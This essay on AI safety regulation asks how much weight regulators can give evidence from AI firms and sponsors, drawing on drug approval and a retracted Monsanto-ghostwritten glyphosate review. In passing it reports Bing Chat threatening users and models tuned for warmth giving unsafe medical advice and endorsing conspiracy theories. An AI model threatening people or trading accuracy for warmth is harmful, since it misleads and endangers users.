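# How far research written or funded by interested parties can justify AI safety standards

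## Safety standards, the evidence behind them and who produces it

A regulatory standard is a requirement, threshold or test that a law or regulator makes binding, or that gives firms a recognised way to comply with the law. Drugs and pesticides have had such standards for decades. Governments are now writing them for artificial intelligence, especially for general-purpose models, such as chatbots and coding agents, which one company trains and many people use for different purposes. The rules are meant to address harms such as cyberattacks, biological weapons built with a model's help, and unintended failures. A regulator needs evidence about the models to justify a rule, but the firms that the rule would bind, known as the regulated parties, hold most of the data, computing power and expertise that could produce it.

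Companies built 87 of the 95 notable AI models of 2025 and universities built one, according to the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey by Stanford University's research institute HAI. (The research group Epoch AI picks the "notable" models by hand, so the count covers only prominent models.) The developers of 80 of the 95 did not release the training code, which limits how far outsiders can reproduce results or check safety claims. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars, too much for independent scientists to repeat the work. It also notes that the companies have internal systems more capable than any the public can use.

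The imbalance in people and chips is real but smaller than some critics claim. Hatheway (2026) wrote in an opinion article, *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go into the private sector. Wally Boston's *AI in Academia* cites AI Index figures that put the share lower, at 62.75% in 2024, down from a peak of 77% in 2022. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. But owning chips is different from using them to build or study the most capable models, and Epoch AI also estimates that most AI computing power probably does not go to frontier laboratories.

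Even a regulator with full access to a model would lack much of the relevant evidence. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (2026) lists seven sources of asymmetry between AI firms and the people who seek evidence from them, including training data, internal documentation, logs of how customers use the system, and the tools for analysing all of these. Firms do not necessarily hand over what they have. Industry supplied 37% of the witnesses at AI-related hearings of the US Congress in 2025 and academia 15%, according to Stanford HAI's *Policy and Governance* (2026). Yet *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) found that business commenters in federal rulemaking on AI offered no more technical information than other commenters.

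### What a regulator needs evidence for

"Is there evidence for this standard?" is really four questions, and a source that can answer one of them may be useless for another:

1. Does the hazard exist?
2. Where should the threshold lie?
3. Does the required measure work?
4. Does a given firm comply?

*The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar chain for technology policy in general. Somebody notices a possible harm, researchers establish that the product causes it, and somebody then shows that a remedy is practical and worth its cost. Industry can influence each of these steps.

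The existence of a hazard is the easiest of the four to establish from a company's own work. One sound demonstration that a model can break into a protected network is enough to show that the hazard exists, whoever ran it. Firms are also often the first to learn of a hazard. Asbestos companies were among the first to notice that the fibre damaged lungs, because their own employees fell ill.

Setting a threshold requires much more evidence. The regulator has to know how harm varies with something measurable across a range of models, and to draw a line at a defensible point. Products in mature safety-critical industries often have to meet a numerical reliability target, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that computer scientists cannot yet give assurances of that kind about AI. The available measures can also miss the harm altogether. In one experiment the report describes,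 researchers tuned language models to sound warm, and the models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice. Their scores on standard benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions) stayed close to those of the more reliable versions, so a threshold based on those benchmarks would have treated the two alike.

Showing that a measure works requires comparing outcomes with and without it, and usually only the firm has the data. A paper by Facebook employees reported that hate speech fell substantially after the platform banned a group of key accounts. Bak-Coleman and colleagues object that hate speech rose during the protests of 2020 and then declined on every platform, so almost any step taken at the peak would have looked effective. They also know of no published Facebook research on an intervention that failed.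 Similarly, several leading AI developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, but there is little evidence on how well these work in the long run.

A firm's word is worth least as evidence of its own compliance, because its conduct is what is being judged. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, compare relying on it to letting companies check their own homework. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) identifies a more awkward problem with models that a company uses only in-house. Whether a law covers a developer may depend on how much computing power went into training and on what the model can do, but the regulator must show that the law applies before it can compel the developer to reveal these facts.

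### Interested and independent evidence

Self-authored evidence is research or reports written by the organisation whose product, conduct or policy proposal they concern. Sponsor-funded evidence is work by others that a party with a stake in the result pays for. The sponsor may be a company, or a foundation that wants a particular law. Both kinds are interested evidence. Evidence is independent when no party with a stake controls its funding, design, data access or publication.

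Since there are four conditions, independence comes in degrees. A university team may live on public grants and still work only with the records that a company chose to release. A third-party evaluator, meaning an organisation outside the AI company that tests its models or reviews its safety practices, may take no fee and still need permission to publish. When outsiders assess AI models with the help of non-public information, Brundage and colleagues note, the developer can substantially influence the timing, the scope and the publication of the work. They propose four "assurance levels", which grade audits largely by how much the auditor has to take on the company's word. The lowest level matches the best of current practice. At the highest, auditors could rule out material deception by the company, and nobody yet knows how to do that. (Several of the authors work for organisations that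 test or insure AI systems, and so have an interest of their own in a market for audits.)

A sponsor has several ways to shape results without fraud:

- It can leave findings unpublished. Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users in 2023, and the company never released a public report on the causes, as Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, recall.
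- It can choose the design. Twitter's researchers measured how far fact-checking notes reduced engagement with a post only from the moment the note appeared, when most of the sharing was already over.
- It can choose whom to fund. Drug companies backed the heart researchers whose methods tended to show that a class of drugs was safe, and those researchers rose to the top of their field.
- It can control access. Twitter told some academics to delete the data they had collected or pay $42,000 a month.

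The last three cases come from Bak-Coleman and colleagues, who are careful not to accuse the funded scientists of misconduct. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (2026) likewise attributes much of the bias to misaligned incentives. A company supports people whose topics and methods already suit it, which skews the literature in its favour. The funding effect is the measured tendency of sponsored studies to favour the sponsor more often than other studies do, and its size is best established for drug research.

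There are also arguments in favour of industry involvement in research. *Collaboration or Corporate Capture?* (2023), a study of industry's place in language-processing research, cites findings that academics with industry funding publish more and can take up more novel questions, as well as the philosophical view that applied industrial research need not be less sound than theoretical work. Its examples of the more damaging biases are "preference bias", where a result unduly reflects what the researchers wanted to find, and "sponsorship bias", which leads to dubious claims based on too little evidence. Preference bias can also affect researchers who have no sponsor.

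### How much a report should change a regulator's mind

Probability theory gives a way to put the difference between sources into numbers. All the figures in this example are illustrative. Take a source that reports either "safe" or "dangerous". The weight of a report of "safe" depends on its likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = (chance of the report if the product is safe) ÷ (chance of the report if it is dangerous)

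The regulator multiplies the prior odds of safety by this ratio to get the new odds. Suppose the regulator starts with a 50% probability of safety, or odds of 1 to 1. An interested source reports "safe" with probability 0.9 when the product is safe and 0.6 when it is dangerous. The ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.6 = 1.5, so the odds become 1.5 to 1 and the probability of safety rises to 60%. For a more independent source, the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.2, so the ratio is 4.5 and the probability of safety rises to 82%. The results differ only because the interested source is more likely to report that a dangerous product is safe, and the regulator cannot tell how likely that is from the favourable report itself.

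Withholding findings can by itself make the better source almost as weak as the worse one. Suppose a company runs four separate studies, each as good as the independent source's, and publishes only a favourable one. If the product is dangerous, the chance that at least one study finds it safe is 1 − 0.8⁴, or about 0.59. If the product is safe, the chance is almost 1. The ratio of the second chance to the first is about 1.7, down from 4.5 for a single study, so the regulator should be only 63% confident that the product is safe, even though everything the company published is true.

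Counting the same evidence more than once causes the opposite error. Five independent experiments, each with a likelihood ratio of 4.5, have a combined ratio of 4.5⁵, or about 1,845, which raises a 50% prior above 99.9%. Five papers that report the same experiment count once, so the ratio stays at 4.5 and the probability at 82%.

Medical reviewers have sometimes counted the same study more than once. Chau, Ofori-Manteaw and colleagues (2026), in *How publish-or-perish culture drives evidence fragmentation in oncology*, cite a case in which covert duplicate publication led reviewers to overestimate a treatment's benefit by 23%. Cochrane, the organisation that sets the rules for many medical reviews, now requires reviewers to group all reports of the same study and count them as one. Senn (2009), in *Overstating the evidence*, thought double counting was a more serious problem than missing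 studies, though it had received less attention.

The "count once" rule applies to pure repetition, but many second opinions add something. *When experts disagree* (2006), a paper in the philosophy journal *Episteme*, argues that an opinion can still have value when it isn't independent. The arithmetic allows for this because the second source contributes its own ratio: the chance that it agrees with the first when the first is right, divided by the chance that it agrees when the first is wrong. Someone who merely copies agrees either way and contributes a factor of 1. A reviewer who rechecks the analysis without running a new experiment might endorse a correct result with probability 0.95 and a wrong one with probability 0.7, for a factor of about 1.4. That would raise the regulator's confidence modestly, from 82% to 86%.

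The same logic explains why a statement against interest, a claim that harms the interests of the party making it, is strong evidence. The interested source above reports "dangerous" with probability 0.4 when the product is dangerous and 0.1 when it is safe. The likelihood ratio is therefore 4 in favour of danger when it reports "dangerous", but only 1.5 in favour of safety when it reports "safe". Even 0.1 is probably too high, because a company has good reason to double-check before it condemns a safe product. If it calls a safe product dangerous only 2% of the time, the ratio is 20, which raises a 50% prior probability of danger to 95%. The ratio for a report of danger from the independent source is 8.

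Internal findings that a company never meant to release carry similar weight, since nobody wrote them to persuade a regulator. ExxonMobil's scientists accurately projected global warming in the late 1970s, and the company did not disclose the work. Meta's researchers found that "eating disorder adjacent" material made up 10.5% of what teenagers with body-image problems saw on the platform, compared with 3.3% for other teenagers. Public warnings need more caution, because an AI company that announces how dangerous its model is may also be advertising how capable it is, or supporting a rule that would burden its rivals more. A warning that benefits the company is not a statement against interest, so it doesn't deserve the extra weight.

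### Circular justification

Support for a standard is circular if it ultimately rests on the standard's own proponents or on the practice of the firms the standard is meant to judge. This can happen in three ways.

Several citations can lead back to a single source. For example, a policy institute might propose a limit and cite a review, which cites a working paper, which cites the institute's own earlier estimate. The experiment, dataset or judgement at which such a chain ends is its root source. A citation audit follows the chain to the root source and records who wrote it and who paid for it. The justification is circular if the root source is the proponent's own unsupported claim, but not if it is a sound independent experiment, although even then the length of the chain adds no support.

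A standard can also consist of what firms already do. If a rule requires "industry best practice" and the regulator determines what that is by looking at the industry, the leading firms pass by definition, so their passing is no evidence of safety. Existing practice is still useful evidence that a measure is feasible and affordable, but it doesn't show that the measure is sufficient.

A firm may also choose the test that it must pass. If it can run many tests and submit only the one that came out well, it will pass about as often with a dangerous model as with a safe one. The likelihood ratio is then close to 1, and the regulator learns almost nothing from the result. Companies test their models for safety but rarely publish results on a common set of benchmarks that outsiders could compare, according to AI News's report on the AI Index. The index's chapter on responsible AI, in Stanford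 HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, adds that transparency about the leading models declined in 2025. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to set the metrics and criteria instead of validating the ones a company has chosen.

### Discounting a claim and dismissing it

Rejecting a claim because of who makes it is a fallacy, and the arithmetic doesn't support it. The interested source's favourable report had a ratio of 1.5, so it is still evidence of safety, though weak. It would count against the product only if the source were more likely to call a dangerous product safe than to call a safe one safe.

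A source's interest also matters less when others can check its claims. *Argument Screens Off Authority*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that someone who can examine an argument has little need to weigh the person offering it. One contributor to the discussion there makes an exception for subjects such as global warming, where there are so many observations that a lay reader does better to choose an authority than to check them all. AI regulators may have a manageable amount of evidence to check, but often the company has not released it, and they have only the source's incentives and record to go on.

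A dispute about AI policy included both kinds of criticism. In 2024 seventeen researchers published an article arguing that highly committal AI rules should meet a high standard of evidence. Casper and colleagues objected that its four proposed milestones were too vague for anyone to tell when policymakers had reached them. They also found that five of the authors had ties to AI and technology companies, including Meta, that were not disclosed in the article. A later note acknowledged unlisted affiliations without naming them. The objection about vague milestones holds whoever wrote the article, while the undisclosed ties give readers grounds to trust the authors' unsupported judgements less but do not weaken their arguments.

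Casper and colleagues also warn against demanding too much evidence. In the debates over tobacco in the 1960s and fossil fuels in the 1980s, calls for more evidence served to postpone regulation, and the industries that gained from delay were well placed to keep the evidence scarce. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evidence dilemma" in which a rule based on limited evidence may be useless or harmful, but waiting may leave society exposed. A regulator that rejected all evidence from interested parties would make the dilemma worse, because it would have almost no evidence left about many AI models. Casper and colleagues would start with rules that make evidence available, which can be justified by a much weaker case about the hazard than a ban or a numerical limit can.

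## Drug approval: binding decisions based on company-run trials

Drug approval is the strongest precedent for basing binding decisions on evidence from interested parties. Before a company can sell a new medicine in the United States, it must convince the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the medicine is safe and effective, mainly with trials it has paid for and run itself. (Pesticide makers also submit their own studies to regulators.) *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) reports that industry funds an estimated 70% of clinical trials, and a late-stage trial costs $35 million on average. The FDA can use company trials because it does not have to trust the company's account of them.

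### What the company has to hand over

Before a trial starts, the company sends the FDA a protocol that specifies who can take part, what treatment they get and which measurement (the primary outcome) will decide whether the drug has worked. Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) point out in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* that this prevents a company from hiding a failed trial from the agency or switching to a better-looking outcome afterwards.

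Doctors and outside researchers do not see what the company files with the FDA, so they need a public record of which trials exist. ClinicalTrials.gov, a public register, opened in 2000, but registrations lagged until leading medical journals required advance registration for publication. In 2005 the registration rate rose by 73% in five months. A 2007 law made registration compulsory for many trials and added a public database of results. Enforcement has been weak. Turner and colleagues report that by 2022 the government had left more than $5 billion in fines uncollected. A register also helps only if its entries are accurate, and *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline for writing trial protocols, warns that the primary outcome in the register often differs from the one in the protocol.

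During a trial, the company and its investigators must follow good clinical practice, an international set of rules on patient consent, ethical review and record-keeping. The record-keeping rules let FDA inspectors visit a hospital and compare the company's data with the patients' original files.

US regulations (eCFR) then require the company to submit a summary of its results and tables with the data on each patient in each study, apart from any that the FDA agrees in advance are irrelevant. The company must also include the individual record of every patient who died during a study or dropped out because of an adverse event, whether or not the drug is thought to be the cause, and even if the patient was taking a placebo. The FDA can ask for more, and if the company takes longer than 30 days to reply, the agency may extend its review and so delay the drug's launch. Outside researchers rarely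 get data this detailed. *SPIRIT 2025* cites a sample of 224 trials of covid-19 treatments, of which only 50 shared data on individual patients.

FDA staff use the data to check the company's analysis. *Reviews Complete and Acceptable?*, a guide to the agency's procedures, explains that reviewers are likely to redo or extend the company's analyses. For example, a reviewer who disagrees with the company about which patients should count can test the drug's effectiveness again on a different set. This can reveal problems that journals miss. RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, reported that a group of experts had noticed a pattern in which a drug's main trials succeed on their primary outcomes, but the FDA then finds serious risks or flaws in the underlying data. The experts concluded that ordinary peer review is not strict enough to vet complex raw data.

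The FDA's own analysis can also be disputed. In 2015 its reviewers reanalysed four unsuccessful trials of the antidepressant gepirone, using an outcome other than the trials' primary one. Pink Sheet's *Defining 'Substantial Efficacy'* reports that some members of the agency's advisory committee thought this looked like cherry-picking. But the committee still concluded by a large majority that the drug's effectiveness was unproven. The FDA approved gepirone in 2023.

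Reanalysis can expose a misleading calculation but may not detect skilfully invented patients. Inspections and penalties are the main protection against such fabrication. Knowingly making a false statement to the FDA is a federal crime, and the agency can disqualify a dishonest investigator from future trials. It can also withdraw a drug's approval if the application contained an untrue statement of material fact.

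### The size of the funding effect

The best-known estimate of the funding effect comes from *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 Cochrane review by Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues. It covered 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs or medical devices with studies that had other sponsors. The industry-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to conclude in its favour (1.19 to 1.51). If 50 of every 100 studies with other sponsors found that the product worked, about 64 of every 100 industry-sponsored studies would.

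The industry-sponsored studies did as well as the others on most standard measures of quality, such as how they assigned patients to treatments, so carelessness does not explain the difference. They did better on blinding, which means keeping patients and doctors from knowing who gets which treatment. However, their conclusions agreed with their results less often. Lundh and colleagues inferred that the bias enters in ways that the usual quality checklists do not detect. They rated the evidence on results as moderate in quality and the evidence on conclusions as low.

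This comparison cannot separate the effect of the money from the effect of what companies choose to test, since they may simply back better drugs. To address this, *Commercial funding and estimated intervention effects in randomized clinical trials* (Nejstgaard, Laursen and colleagues, 2023) pooled research that compares trials of similar treatments, covering 2,725 trials. It found no statistically significant overall effect of commercial funding. But in the studies that assessed whether the funder was likely to have influenced a trial's design, conduct or reporting, trials with a high risk of such influence exaggerated the benefit by 12% on average. *Association Between Commercial Funding and Estimated Intervention Effects in Randomized Trials* (Nejstgaard, Clayton and colleagues), a larger project by many of the same researchers, has since reported a preliminary figure of about 10% for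 commercial funding in general.

Oostrom's newer estimate is much larger, and her method is more direct. She looked for pairs of psychiatric drugs that had been compared in several trials with different sponsors. For example, Wyeth was the only funder of fourteen trials comparing its antidepressant Effexor with Eli Lilly's Prozac. Effexor did better in twelve of those, but in only one of the three trials with other funding. Across 509 published trials, a drug appeared 49% more effective, relative to the other treatments in the trial, when its own manufacturer was involved. She also found that companies tend to test more effective drugs and to test them against weaker competitors, which confirms the suspicion about the older comparisons.

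Oostrom's figure may be larger than the others partly because of how she defines a sponsor. Most research counts any trial that Eli Lilly pays for as commercially funded, even though Eli Lilly would like a competitor's drug such as Effexor to do badly. Oostrom records which drug the sponsor sells. The effect was 83% when she compared only trials with different industry sponsors, and 39% in the drug pairs that also had trials without industry funding. Her results come mostly from antidepressants, and the effect for antipsychotics alone was not statistically significant.

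The cause of the funding effect matters more to a regulator than its exact size. Oostrom attributes most of the effect to unfavourable trials going unpublished. Measured differences in trial design, such as dose, length and the severity of patients' illness, explained only about 4% of it, though with a wide margin of error. To estimate the role of publication, she added copies of the unpublished trials she had, to stand in for those she lacked. The effect shrank by 50% or 90%, depending on how many trials she assumed were missing. These calculations are rough, as she acknowledges, but if they are roughly right, a regulator that sees every trial avoids much of the funding effect.

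Complete data does not remove all of a company's influence, because the company can also improve its chances by having its trial ask an easy question. A noninferiority trial tests only whether a new drug is no worse than an existing one by more than a set margin. *Head-to-head randomized trials are mostly industry sponsored* found that 55 of 57 industry-funded trials of this or a closely related design gave the result the sponsor wanted. The regulator therefore also needs a say in the design.

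### What journals reported and what the FDA saw

Researchers can check journal articles about antidepressant trials directly against the FDA's files on the same trials. Turner's group first did this in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (2008), for 74 trials of 12 drugs. In the journals, 94% of the published trials appeared to have succeeded, but the FDA had judged 51% of all 74 positive. The 2022 update made the same comparison for 30 trials of four newer drugs.

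| What happened to the trial | Older drugs: FDA judged it positive | Older drugs: FDA judged it negative or questionable | Newer drugs: positive | Newer drugs: not positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published in line with the FDA's view | 37 | 3 | 15 | 7 |
| Published as if positive | – | 11 | – | 2 |
| Not published | 1 | 22 | 0 | 6 |

For the older drugs, most of the gap arose because 22 unsuccessful trials were never published and 11 more were published in a way that suggested success. Of the 51 published trials, 48 looked positive. The drugs' benefit also appeared 32% larger in the journals than in the FDA's data, with the inflation ranging from 11% to 69% for individual drugs. The data did not show whether companies had withheld the missing trials or journals had rejected them.

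The update shows how a company can publish a failed trial and still give readers the wrong impression. Two trials of the antidepressant desvenlafaxine failed on their primary outcomes. The sponsor's researchers published them only as a pooled analysis and accounted for dropouts using a different method from the one planned. The pooled result was statistically significant and appeared in the abstract, while the separate failures were reported several pages into the results. When Turner and colleagues pooled the two trials using the planned method, the benefit was small and not statistically significant.

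Reporting has improved. Journals accurately reported about one in ten unsuccessful trials of older drugs, but 7 of 15 for newer ones. The inflation in the measured benefit halved, from 0.10 to 0.05 on a standardised scale, and disappeared when Turner and colleagues counted only the doses that the FDA had clearly approved. For the two newest drugs, both approved in 2013, they found no selective reporting. They think registration and the 2007 law probably played a major part, but that lawsuits and bad publicity might have produced much of the improvement anyway.

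So the same company data misled journal readers more than they misled the agency, because the agency had all of the data. This is good evidence for giving regulators complete access, but it does not show that the FDA judged the drugs accurately. Turner and colleagues treated the FDA's files as correct and measured how far the journals departed from them. A flaw that the company had built into a trial would affect both sources equally, so their method would not reveal it.

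A regulator that sees all the trial data may still not make a strict decision. The antidepressant vilazodone succeeded in two of its seven trials, and the other five went unpublished. The FDA knew about all seven when it approved the drug in 2011. There was a case for approval, since three of the five failed trials had tested only lower doses than the two successful ones. But complete data cannot settle where to set the threshold for approval, including how many failed trials a regulator should tolerate.

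### Heart trials before and after registration

Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, examined 55 large heart trials, all testing drugs or supplements and funded by the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, a US government agency. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 later trials (8%). This drop is often linked to registering trials in advance, which was done for none of the earlier trials and all of the later ones.

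Registration could have caused the drop by making researchers commit to a primary outcome in advance. A trial measures many things, and without that commitment researchers can build the article around whichever result came out best. Of the 25 later trials, 12 found a significant benefit on some cardiovascular measure other than the primary outcome. If the researchers had been free to choose their main outcome afterwards, almost half of the trials might have reported a success.

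Kaplan and Irvin say that their design cannot show cause. Researchers had registered every trial in the later group and none in the earlier group, so anything else that changed around 2000 could produce the same pattern. For example, ordinary heart care improved, which leaves a new treatment less room to help. The institute also took a more direct part in running its trials. Kaplan and Irvin could rule out some other explanations, because researchers compared treatments with placebos about as often in both periods and nearly all trials of this size are published. The trials were publicly funded, although companies contributed money or drugs to 23 of the later 25, so the drop is weak evidence of how registration affects trials that a company runs alone.

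Oostrom's data fill part of that gap. In the psychiatric trials she studied, the sponsor's advantage was significantly smaller after the journals' 2005 rule. It was also smaller in registered trials than in unregistered ones, though that difference was less certain. She too cautions that norms about openness were changing at the same time.

### Which of these conditions AI regulators have

Drug regulators rely on agreed endpoints, legal power over data and a product that stays the same after approval. AI regulators have some of that legal power, but they mostly lack agreed endpoints, and AI products change much more than drugs do.

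Antidepressant trials usually use a score on a standard depression scale as their endpoint, or primary outcome, and researchers commonly count a patient as having responded if the score falls by at least half. Even in medicine, companies and regulators sometimes disagree about endpoints. RAPS reported on a review of 22 applications that the FDA had at first rejected, and a dispute over the primary endpoint was among the reasons in eight of them. But the FDA can settle such a dispute by withholding approval. AI has many benchmarks, but no accepted score at which a model counts as safe.

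AI standards are also mostly about harm, where the drug precedent is weakest. Turner and colleagues studied whether drugs worked, not whether they were safe. The Cochrane review found only four papers on whether sponsorship affects the reporting of harms, and rated their evidence very low in quality. A trial with a few hundred patients can measure an average benefit fairly well and still miss a rare injury. For a regulator, rare but catastrophic misuse of an AI model is much more like the rare injury.

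AI regulators have come closest to the FDA in their legal power over data. Since August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has allowed the European Commission to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models itself and fine developers that supply misleading information. These powers are weaker than the FDA's, because developers do not need approval before they release a model and the Commission has to know what to ask for. The Act also does not require developers to register each safety test before they run it, an idea some researchers have proposed for technology studies in general. Without such a register, a regulator may never learn about tests that went badly.

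A drug's chemistry stays the same from the trial to the pharmacy, and the FDA can test samples in its own laboratories to confirm this. An AI developer may update a model every few months, and can change the model's instructions, safeguards or tools without retraining it. Anyone can modify an open-weight model, whose trained parameters are free to download. A regulator could require the developer to keep an exact copy of the version it tested, but the results would apply only to that version in the setting where it was tested, and the regulator would have to decide which changes call for new tests.

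AI regulators have one advantage over the FDA, which can reanalyse a $35 million trial but can seldom afford to repeat it. Many tests of AI models run automatically, so a regulator with access to the model could repeat the developer's tests and add some that the developer has never seen. Repeating an uplift study, which compares how well people do a task with and without a model's help, would cost more because the regulator would have to recruit people and give them time to do the work.

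## The glyphosate safety review and Monsanto's hidden part in it

Pesticide makers, like drug companies, send regulators studies of their own products. Monsanto went further with its weedkiller Roundup. Internal emails indicate that its employees wrote much of a safety review that a journal published under the names of three outside scientists. Roundup's active ingredient, glyphosate, is the most widely used herbicide in the world, and scientists still disagree about whether it causes cancer.

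The review appeared in 2000 in *Regulatory Toxicology and Pharmacology*. Its named authors were Gary Williams, a pathologist at New York Medical College, Robert Kroes, a toxicologist at the University of Utrecht, and Ian Munro, a toxicologist at the firm Cantox. They concluded that Roundup "does not pose a health risk to humans" as people then used it or were likely to use it.

A review article contains no new experiments. Its authors collect existing studies, decide which ones to trust and draw conclusions from them. Readers can normally check those studies themselves, but the glyphosate review based its conclusions about cancer on studies that Monsanto had never published. Readers had to rely on the authors' judgement, so it mattered a great deal who the authors were.

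### The emails and the company's denial

In 2015 the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, classified glyphosate as "probably carcinogenic to humans". Roundup users who had developed non-Hodgkin's lymphoma, a group of blood cancers, sued Monsanto, and in 2017 the litigation made many of its internal emails public. In a 2015 email, an employee discussed producing a new paper cheaply by having Monsanto write it and outside scientists who "would just edit & sign their names so to speak". The employee added that Monsanto had handled the paper by Williams, Kroes and Munro this way, according to Retraction Watch's *Glyphosate safety article retracted eight years after Monsanto ghostwriting revealed in court* (2025).

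In other messages, employees praised one another for "writing" the manuscript, and one hoped it would become the standard reference on glyphosate's safety. In *Landmark glyphosate safety study retracted for Monsanto ghostwriting, other ethics problems*, the campaign group U.S. Right to Know describes a 2001 email in which a Monsanto scientist asked whether the "team of people" who had worked on the paper could have Roundup polo shirts as a reward.

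Monsanto denied that its scientists had ghostwritten the review. A spokeswoman told Fortune (2017) that the accusation came from "cherry-picking" one email out of 10 million pages. Bayer, which bought Monsanto in 2018, maintains that Monsanto's involvement "did not rise to the level of authorship" and that the paper disclosed it properly (Undark, 2026). New York Medical College looked into the matter in 2017 and found no evidence that Williams had broken its rule against signing ghostwritten work.

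Bayer's point about disclosure has some support from Jennifer Sass, a scientist at an environmental group who had signed a letter criticising the journal in 2002. She read the review for a 2017 magazine article, which the campaign site GMWatch reposted, and said that it did not look like "what we normally call ghostwriting", because the acknowledgements made Monsanto's heavy involvement clear. Her comment deserves weight because it went against her interest. But the acknowledgements thanked Monsanto's scientists for exposure assessments, discussions and "scientific support", so a careful reader would have learned that the company had helped, but not that its employees had drafted the text.

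Because the emails were internal, they are strong evidence about who wrote the review, but they contain much less evidence about whether glyphosate is safe. The hidden authorship led readers to give the review more weight. On the earlier illustrative figures, readers who thought the review was independent would have been 82% confident that glyphosate was safe, instead of 60%.

### The retraction

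The journal did nothing for eight years. Alexander Kaurov, a doctoral researcher at Victoria University of Wellington, and Naomi Oreskes, a historian of science at Harvard, asked it to retract the paper in July 2025. Martin van den Berg, the co-editor-in-chief who handled the request, told Retraction Watch that their request was the first complaint to reach him directly and that the journal could have acted in 2017. He published the retraction in late November 2025.

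Nestle (2025), in *Better late than never*, lists the main grounds in his notice:

- The conclusions about cancer rested only on unpublished Monsanto studies.
- The authors left out other long-term studies of toxicity and cancer that already existed in 1999.
- Monsanto employees had apparently helped to write the article, and the acknowledgements did not describe them as co-writers.
- Monsanto may have paid the authors without the article disclosing it.

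Van den Berg wrote to Williams, the only surviving author, and got no reply. He argued that nobody could tell which parts Monsanto had written, so the integrity of the conclusions was in doubt and he had lost confidence in them. He took no position on whether glyphosate causes cancer.

### How far the review spread

Kaurov and Oreskes had brought the journal their study of the paper's influence, *The afterlife of a ghost-written paper* (2025). They tracked citations of the review in academic papers, government and policy documents, and Wikipedia, and checked whether those citing it mentioned where it came from. The review was among the most-cited 0.1% of academic publications on glyphosate. The citation database Web of Science lists 614 citations, while the toxicologist Ian Shaw gives a figure of 1,311 in Science Media Centre's *Glyphosate safety paper retracted after 25 years*.

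Kaurov and Oreskes found that the vast majority of academic papers citing the review did not acknowledge its questionable origins, and that most policy documents also cited it uncritically. Authors writing before 2017 could hardly have known about those origins. A 2011 Canadian Forest Service publication, for instance, used the review to answer a question about cancer and praised such reviews as the most credible sources available. The more damaging finding is that most citations still carried no caveat after the emails came out.

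Kaurov and Oreskes report in Undark's *The Impact of a Ghostwritten Paper on the Fate of Glyphosate* that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and Health New Zealand were among those that kept citing the review. Health New Zealand's 2024 guideline for officers who investigate pesticide drift relies on it for the statement that glyphosate has low acute toxicity, meaning that a single exposure does little harm. The disputed risk is cancer, so this example shows careless citation more clearly than it shows a wrong decision about that risk.

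Kaurov and Oreskes studied the editing history of Wikipedia's articles on Roundup and glyphosate-based herbicides. Several editors had tried to add a note about the ghostwriting, but more senior editors removed it each time. They defended the paper by saying that it had passed peer review and that no journal had retracted it. Peer review at this journal deserved little confidence. A 2017 analysis found that 96% of the papers on tobacco or nicotine that it published between January 2013 and June 2015 had authors with ties to the tobacco industry, and none reached a negative conclusion. The journal has since changed editors and now refuses work that tobacco companies support. The glyphosate paper has also been retracted, so the senior editors' second argument no longer holds.

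This study is itself sponsor-funded. The Rockefeller Family Fund paid for it, and opponents of the retraction link the fund to campaigns of litigation against industry. Kaurov also told AgFunderNews, in *Landmark glyphosate paper retracted in random reckoning for a scientific relic*, that neither he nor Oreskes is a toxicologist. Neither fact does much damage to the results, because anyone can look up the citing documents and see whether they contain a caveat. Both would matter more if Kaurov and Oreskes had tried to judge the toxicology. What their method can't establish is why people cited the review, or whether any of them would have reached a different conclusion without it. (A later section applies the same kind of citation audit to AI policy.)

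### The case for reversing the retraction

In July 2026, 66 researchers, most of them toxicologists, asked the journal to reinstate the paper. They called the retraction censorship in an editorial, *Retraction of the Landmark Glyphosate Safety Publication by Williams, Kroes and Munro* (Borgert, Abdollahi and colleagues, 2026). They mainly argue that van den Berg identified no scientific error and no proven fraud. They also say he should have sought a refereed rebuttal if he doubted the paper.

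They also answer the charge that the review left studies out. The missing studies belonged to Monsanto's competitors, which kept them confidential, so Monsanto could not have shared them, and the review disclosed the gap. This means the authors did not hide those studies, but it also confirms that the paper's conclusion about cancer depended on one company's data about its own product.

Some of their complaints about procedure are fair. Van den Berg apparently did not contact the Monsanto scientists named in the paper, who could have explained who wrote what, and his notice did not mention the college's inquiry. Two of the three authors had died and could not defend themselves. Still, the absence of a proven error is a weaker defence for a review than for an experiment, which another laboratory can repeat no matter who ran it. This review's value depended on the judgement of three supposedly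 independent experts about data that others could not see, and the emails put their independence in doubt.

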